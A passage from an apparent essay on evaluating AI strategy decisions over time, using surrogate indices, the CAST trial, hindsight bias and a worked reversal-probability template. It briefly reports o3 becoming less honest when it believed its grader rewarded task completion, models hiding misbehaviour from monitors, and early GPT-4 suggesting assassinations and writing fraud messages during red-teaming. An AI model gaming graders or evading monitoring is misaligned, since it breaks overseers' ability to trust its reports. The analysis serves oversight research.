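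Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training experiment in California that had nine years of results. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to predict the average effect over all nine years. The prediction was also more precise than the direct measurement, with standard errors 35% smaller, because it excludes later changes in people's employment that had nothing to do with the programme.

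This was a fairly easy test because the early indicator was the same thing as the late outcome, measured sooner. Also, staff at Riverside, one of the main sites, pushed people to take a job quickly, and Card and colleagues' results suggest that the effects of such programmes stay steady. A two-year course would be harder to judge. Its students would have no job after 18 months, so the index would predict lasting harm. The indicators would miss the skills they were learning, which would affect their later employment.

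In Tennessee, the same assumption would have failed in the opposite direction. Children who know more letters at age four tend to do better at school later, partly because they also have larger vocabularies and more help at home. Teaching a child the alphabet doesn't provide those advantages. A surrogate index built from tests at the end of preschool would therefore have predicted a lasting gain, but the children were behind by third grade.

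### The CAST heart-drug trial

An indicator can also improve while the outcome gets worse from the start. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors commonly prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, assuming this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption. Researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to keep taking it or get a placebo.

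Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, as doctors intended. But the extra beats were partly a sign of a damaged heart, which the drugs didn't repair, and the drugs could themselves cause fatal heart rhythms. Recording patients' heartbeats for longer would have made the indicator more precise but no better at predicting survival. The researchers discovered the harm by comparing deaths among treated patients with deaths in a control group, just under two years after enrolling the first patients.

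Something similar happened with OpenAI's o3, on a much smaller scale. In Højmark and colleagues' test, further training made the model more likely to keep its promise if it believed its grader rewarded honesty, but much less likely if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. An evaluator who tested only the first condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

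### Indicators for AI decisions

The most important outcome for a surrogate index for AI to predict is whether people stay in control of very capable AI. A judge cannot build such an index because there are no past cases in which that outcome is known. None of the usual candidate indicators therefore has a tested link to it. Some are still worth measuring, mainly because they bear on nearer outcomes that researchers can check.

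| Indicator | What it might show | How it could mislead | Tested link to a nearer outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of safety methods | Whether a team's work or a norm is spreading | Companies may adopt a method on paper, or one that fails on stronger models | For some methods, better behaviour in tests |
| Share of compute spent on safety | Whether a company gives safety work real resources | Companies can relabel other work, and the research may be unproductive | None that is well established |
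| Rate of incidents | How often safeguards fail | Better monitoring raises the count, and models that hide misbehaviour lower it | None until someone measures how many incidents go unnoticed |
| Gap between rivals | How long the leader could afford to slow down | The leader may use the time to race ahead | None, and even the expected sign is disputed |

Adoption is probably the most useful of these, because a judge can follow it from a dated method to a named training run. It also has the best evidence. For example, OpenAI improved its model on most of its own tests by adding training data that rewards truthfulness and awareness of risk. But those tests are themselves early indicators, and they can't show how the same method will work on a model capable enough to recognise a test and behave differently in it.

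Compute shares measure how much of its compute a company puts into safety research. Whether that produces any safety depends on how productive the research is, which Gan had to assume to model a pause. A share can also mislead because of the total it is measured against, as OpenAI's 20% pledge to its Superalignment team did. I would treat a falling share as a warning that a programme is losing support, and a rising one as weak evidence of anything until someone has seen what the compute was used for.

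Incident counts are the easiest of the four to misread. Suppose a company has 50 serious incidents in a year and notices 20% of them, so it records 10. The next year it has 30 and notices 80%, so it records 24. The recorded number has more than doubled, although the true number has fallen by 40%. Better detection may also partly explain Tennessee's extra special-education cases. A company can correct for changes in detection by planting known cases of misbehaviour among its training runs and seeing what fraction its monitors catch. If they catch 16 of 20, the company can estimate the true count by dividing the recorded count by 0.8. This assumes that real misbehaviour is about as easy to spot as the planted kind, which becomes less safe to assume as models improve.

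The gap between rivals is a reasonable indicator of who will build very capable AI first, but that usually isn't the outcome people want to know about. Someone evaluating the chip controls could watch the gap grow for years and learn almost nothing about the risk of a disaster unless they also checked what the leader does with its lead.

#### Building better evidence

Companies could test some of the missing links themselves. A laboratory without enough compute or staff to monitor every lower-risk training run closely could use a lottery to choose which of several similar runs to monitor, as the Tennessee preschools did with their applicants. It could then fairly compare how often monitored and unmonitored runs go wrong. This wouldn't work for the most dangerous runs, which a responsible company would monitor anyway, and results from weak models may not hold for strong ones. A lottery would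 still give better evidence than comparing companies that adopted a safeguard with companies that didn't, since the two groups are likely to differ in many other ways.

They can also preserve material for tests that nobody has invented yet. Chetty and colleagues could return to a housing experiment about 15 years after it ended because they knew which families had won the lottery and could link them to tax records. The equivalent for AI is to keep training logs and copies of models from different stages of training. Højmark and colleagues needed an earlier version of o3, which OpenAI still had, to show that reward-seeking grew during the model's training. If a company deletes old versions to save storage or prevent theft, later researchers won't be able to tell whether a trait was there all along or appeared after a particular decision.

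#### Why the rates don't carry over

The nine reversals in 100 job programmes do not give the chance that an early verdict on an AI decision will reverse. That figure describes thousands of people on fairly similar courses over about three years. AI decisions involve a handful of companies that react to one another, so one company's decision also changes what the companies it is compared with do. Models change so quickly that a relation between an indicator and an outcome in 2024 may not hold in 2027. AI safety programmes also face a deadline that job programmes don't, so they may not have the four years that a trainee can take to catch up.

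The explanations for these reversals apply to AI strategy better than the reversal rates do. Training courses look bad at first because they take people away from the job search that the early indicator measures. A company that moves its best researchers from products to safety will also look worse on revenue and capability for a while, whether or not the safety work succeeds, so those early losses are weak evidence about the final result. Tennessee's preschools looked good at first because they taught the skills on the first test. Anyone evaluating an AI company should be similarly suspicious when it reports early success on a benchmark that its safety training was designed to improve.

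## Writing a verdict that can be revised

People judging an AI strategy decision can't wait 15 years for a follow-up study, so they have to give a verdict on incomplete evidence and correct it later. The verdict will be easier to correct if it separates whether the decision was reasonable given what people knew from whether it has turned out well. People tend to mix up these two questions even when they try not to.

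### A good decision and a good result

Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, each with four possible endings. One event was a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students estimated how likely each ending was from the description alone. Others first read a sentence that presented one ending as the real one. Students who saw only the description gave the British a 34% chance of winning, on average, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57%. Across 24 such comparisons, presenting an ending as real raised its estimated chance every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

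In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an ending but asked them to answer as if they hadn't known it. They still rated that ending 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told it did. In a third, students who knew an ending had to guess what uninformed students had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won put more weight on the caution British officers had learned after early defeats.

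Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. One, with 890 participants, found a clear bias of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two failed, but both added the same unusual question about depression and reported their results in almost the same words, so they may be one study listed twice. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, so it is probably real, but its size in any one case is hard to predict.

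*Outcome bias* means rating a decision by its result even when the judge knows the odds the decision-maker faced. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Seven of the eight students the researchers asked said that results shouldn't affect the rating, but those seven showed the bias too.

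Baron and Hershey found the same thing with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the decision-maker couldn't have known anything more. Students also rated a refusal to gamble more highly if the gamble would have lost. A company that delays a model could likewise be judged more harshly if a rival releases a similar one and nothing goes wrong.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one result. The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. Most participants thought the result should count, so this may be a standard many people would defend. But the few who thought it shouldn't count also gave higher ratings when the operation succeeded.

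Results can be fair evidence about a decision if they reveal something about what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey gave their students all the relevant information, so the results could reveal nothing more, but outsiders rarely know what an AI company's managers knew. A bad result is therefore a good reason to investigate a decision, though the decision may still turn out to have been sound.

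Correcting for one bias may leave the other in place, because Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch found in a study of the 2012 London Olympics that the two were separate. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) suggests that warning people about hindsight bias doesn't help, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might. A judge could therefore start with documents from before the decision, write out the case for each option as it stood then, and rate the decision before looking at the results.

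Writing forecasts down is useful because people misremember them. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, they remembered giving the events that had happened higher chances than they did at the time. Writing plans down may not stop people from feeling that they knew the outcome all along. Rubin discusses a survey of 351 researchers in which those who had registered their plans in advance were no less likely to say they had expected their results. But a dated forecast lets other people check what was predicted.

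### Policies whose reputation changed

Verdicts on government decisions can change often. Bovens and 't Hart's *Understanding Policy Fiascoes* (1996) compares the attempts of London and Paris to build a third airport. Planners in both cities expected air traffic to rise steeply. The French opened Charles de Gaulle Airport in 1974, only two years behind schedule, while the British spent decades on inquiries and then opened a small airport at Stansted. At first the French project looked like a success and the British one a failure. But traffic grew more slowly than forecast, and larger aircraft and better terminals let London's existing airports cope. Paris had three underused airports, and the new one had destroyed a town.

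Bovens and 't Hart added that the verdict might need changing again in ten years or more if a sudden rise in traffic made the spare capacity in Paris valuable. Traffic did grow, and Charles de Gaulle is now one of Europe's busiest airports.

The airport verdicts changed for all three of the reasons that apply to AI decisions. Slower growth in traffic was new evidence about how much the airport would help. Critics who counted the destroyed town used a different standard from planners who judged the airport by whether it opened on time. And if the spare capacity eventually paid for itself, the airport's total effect itself changed from negative to positive.

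A policy's reputation can also worsen while its measured performance stays good. *Revisiting the study of policy failures* (Bovens and 't Hart, 2016) describes an Australian programme that subsidised home insulation during the 2008 financial crisis. Four young workers died in about 200,000 installations, which was better than the industry's usual safety record. But all four died within a few weeks, and the government closed the programme. A judge should therefore record measured effects separately from reputation.

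Compton and 't Hart (2019), in *How to ‘See’ Great Policy Successes*, recommend judging a policy from a series of observations over time instead of a snapshot. This works best when the observation dates are set in advance. According to *Policy Failures and Time-Sensitive Governance*, the outline of an APPAM conference panel, policymakers can influence the period over which people judge them.

### Nathan Labenz and GPT-4

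Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur, publicly changed his mind about how seriously OpenAI had taken the safety of GPT-4. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (Labenz, 2023), he describes getting early access in August 2022 and testing the model for two months as part of the red team, a group of outsiders who try to make a model do harm so that its developer can fix the problems. When he played a radical who wanted to slow AI down, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI later provided a version that was supposed to refuse dangerous requests, but it did not refuse when Labenz asked how to kill as many people as possible.

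Only about half of the roughly 30 testers seemed engaged, and OpenAI wouldn't tell Labenz its conditions for release. He told the company he supported launching GPT-4 because the good would far outweigh the bad. But he also warned that the model was nowhere near under control and that the next generation might be too dangerous to release. He then raised his concerns with a member of OpenAI's board, who had not yet tried GPT-4. OpenAI removed him from the red team for talking to outsiders.

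A year later, Labenz thought much better of OpenAI. It had launched ChatGPT with a weaker model first, and the safeguards worked far better than those he had tested. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Nathan Labenz on the final push for AGI, understanding OpenAI’s leadership drama*, he said a lot more had been going on than he saw. He had feared that OpenAI's effort was negligent, but now called it "definitely serious". He also suspected that OpenAI had been right to release GPT-4 when it did.

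Labenz changed his view because he had new information. He had already supported the launch in 2022, so he wasn't saying that a harmful release had become helpful. Learning what OpenAI had been doing without his knowledge was a good reason to judge its decision more favorably. The fact that no disaster followed the launch was a weaker reason, because a careless company could also have avoided one by luck.

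Some of Labenz's other evidence was about things OpenAI did later, which are weak evidence of how careful it was in 2022. For example, he gave it credit for promising 20% of its compute to the Superalignment team, which apparently never received it. He also noted that his original prompt for writing fraudulent messages had worked on every version of GPT-4 until the newest, which still complied with a subtler one. If he had listed how much each piece of evidence contributed to his verdict, he could have revised it in 2024 by correcting only the part about compute.

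### What to put in a dated verdict

A verdict that someone else can revise needs nine entries:

1. **Outcome:** what the judge is measuring, and in what unit.
2. **Counterfactual:** including who else might have done the same thing and when.
3. **Evaluation date:** the date of the latest figures in the verdict.
4. **End date:** the event that sets it, with a range of possible dates.
5. **Effects so far:** the running total and how uncertain it is.
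6. **Effects still expected:** an average and a range for everything between the evaluation date and the end date.
7. **Chance of reversal:** the probability that the total will have the opposite sign at the end date.
8. **Indicators to watch:** what the judge will measure, and which values would change the verdict.
9. **Review date:** when the next informative result is due, which may not be an anniversary.

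The judge should rate the quality of the original decision separately. Later reviewers should add new entries rather than edit old ones, and say whether a change comes from a real reversal, new evidence or a new standard.

### Calculating the chance of reversal

Suppose a programme's total effect so far is −12 units. The judge expects its remaining effects to add 6 units, but is quite unsure, and describes them with a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 10. The expected total is then −12 + 6 = −6. The total will be positive only if the remaining effects exceed 12, which is 0.6 standard deviations above their mean:

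P(total > 0) = 1 − Φ((12 − 6) / 10) = 1 − Φ(0.6) ≈ 27%

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. The judge would write that the programme has done harm so far and will probably turn out to be harmful overall, with about a 27% chance that it turns out to be beneficial overall.

If powerful AI arrives early, it cuts off some of the later effects. Suppose the forecast covers four years, and each year adds 1.5 units on average with a standard deviation of 5, independently of the other years. Over *n* years the mean is 1.5*n* and the standard deviation is 5√*n*.

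| Years until the end date | Expected total | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.5 | 2% |
| 2 | −9 | 10% |
| 3 | −7.5 | 19% |
| 4 | −6 | 27% |
| 6 | −3 | 40% |

A judge who thinks the end is equally likely to be one or four years away should average the two chances, which gives about 15%. The chance falls even faster if good years tend to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones, for example because nobody knows whether the programme's basic idea works. With two years left, it would be about 4% instead of 10%. These figures don't fit a programme whose main benefit comes at the end date, such as a safety team preparing for the arrival of powerful AI.

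### "The benefits will come later"

The strongest objection to this kind of verdict is that it lets people excuse any failure. A manager whose programme has achieved nothing can always say that its benefits are still on the way. Vagueness also helps the manager in the calculation above. Persuading the judge to double the standard deviation to 20 raises the chance of reversal from 27% to 38%, even though nobody has learned anything good about the programme.

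A claim of delayed benefit should get extra weight only if its supporters specify in advance how the benefit will come about, when it will arrive, what sign should appear before then, and what result would count against the claim.

The sign has to be one that would probably be missing if the claim were false. Suppose the judge starts with a 27% chance that the programme will come out ahead. The sign has an 80% chance of appearing by a given date if the programme will come out ahead, and a 20% chance if it won't. The judge should then raise the 27% to about 60% if the sign appears, and lower it to about 8% if it doesn't. A sign such as happy staff, which might be 90% likely if the claim is true and 85% likely if it is false, would raise the 27% only to about 28%.

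Supporters who miss their date will often ask for another. The judge can agree, but the claim's probability then starts at 9% instead of 27%, and it would fall to about 2% if a second, equally informative sign also failed to appear. Without this rule, supporters could keep moving the date without losing credibility.

These conditions will sometimes count against a programme that would have succeeded. A norm may show no progress until enough companies have adopted it for the others to follow. Its supporters can still look for an earlier sign, for instance by asking companies privately how many rivals would have to adopt the norm before they would. If the supporters can't name any sign, the judge should leave the probability unchanged, however appealing the story is.

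Critics who predict delayed harm should meet the same conditions.

| Condition | "This safety team will pay off later" | "This cap on training will cause a jump later" |
|---|---|---|
| How it happens | Product teams adopt its tests and fix more flaws | Companies keep adding chips, then switch them to training |
| When | By the end of 2028 | Within a year of the cap ending |
| Earlier sign | Two product teams use the tests by mid-2027 | Companies' total compute at least doubles each year under the cap |
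| What would count against it | No product team has used the tests by then | Compute hardly grows, or the government lifts the cap in steps and no jump follows |

Some predicted harms are too serious to wait and see whether they happen, so most of the evidence has to come from the earlier sign. If that sign doesn't appear, the claim becomes less likely but may still deserve attention. A 9% chance of losing control of AI is unacceptable, even though the same chance of wasting a budget is usually acceptable.

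### Acting on a provisional verdict

A judge doesn't need a final verdict if every plausible one would lead to the same action. In the example above, starting the programme was probably a mistake, but its remaining effects average +6, so the company should continue it for now.

We can also estimate the value of learning more before deciding. There is a 27% chance that the programme's remaining effects will be negative, with an average loss of about 6.2 units in those cases. (The 27% matches the chance of reversal only because 12 happens to be twice 6.) Perfect information would let the company stop in time to avoid that loss, so it is worth about 0.27 × 6.2, or 1.7 units. Real studies are imperfect, so they are worth less. If a study or a delay would cost more than 1.7 units, the company should decide without it.

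There is more reason to wait when an action is hard to undo. A company can postpone releasing a model's weights but can't take them back afterward, and a safety team is much easier to close than to rebuild. A result due in six weeks may justify delaying either decision. Waiting also has a bigger downside as the end date approaches. If powerful AI may be only a year away, a six-month study would leave only six months to act on its results.

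### An example verdict

Larkfield is an imaginary AI company. In December 2023, it decided to hold every new model back for 60 days of outside testing before release. An assessor writes this verdict in December 2026:

| Entry | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Quality of the decision | Good. Outside testers had found serious flaws in Larkfield's last two models, and managers reasonably expected the tests to prevent more damage than the delays would cost. |
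| Outcome | Gains and losses to Larkfield and the public, in units of $10 million |
| Counterfactual | Larkfield releases the same models 60 days earlier, after its own tests |
| Evaluation date | 30 November 2026 |
| End date | Arrival of AI that can run Larkfield's research without people, equally likely at the end of 2027 or the end of 2030 |
| Effects so far | −12, from 15 units of lost sales and 3 of prevented damage |
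| Effects still expected | By the end of 2027, +1.5 (standard deviation 5). By the end of 2030, +6 (standard deviation 10), from 20 units of lost sales, 16 of prevented damage as models become more dangerous, and 10 from rivals copying the tests. |
| Expected total | About −8 |
| Chance of reversal | About 15% |
| Indicators to watch | Whether any of the five largest rivals adopts similar tests by 30 June 2027, and how many serious flaws only the outside testers find |
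| What would count against later benefits | No rival has adopted the tests by 30 June 2027. The forecast to 2030 then loses its 10 units from copying and falls to −4. |
| Action for now | Keep the tests, because the remaining effects are positive on average and Larkfield can drop the tests at any time |
| Review date | 1 July 2027 |

If no rival has adopted the tests by the review and the other forecasts haven't changed, Larkfield should shorten or end the 60-day wait. The assessor would add a second entry and cite new evidence as the reason for the change. This change wouldn't be a delayed sign reversal, because the total was negative in both entries. The 2023 decision would still be rated "good" unless the assessor also found that Larkfield's managers had reason at the time to expect so little benefit.
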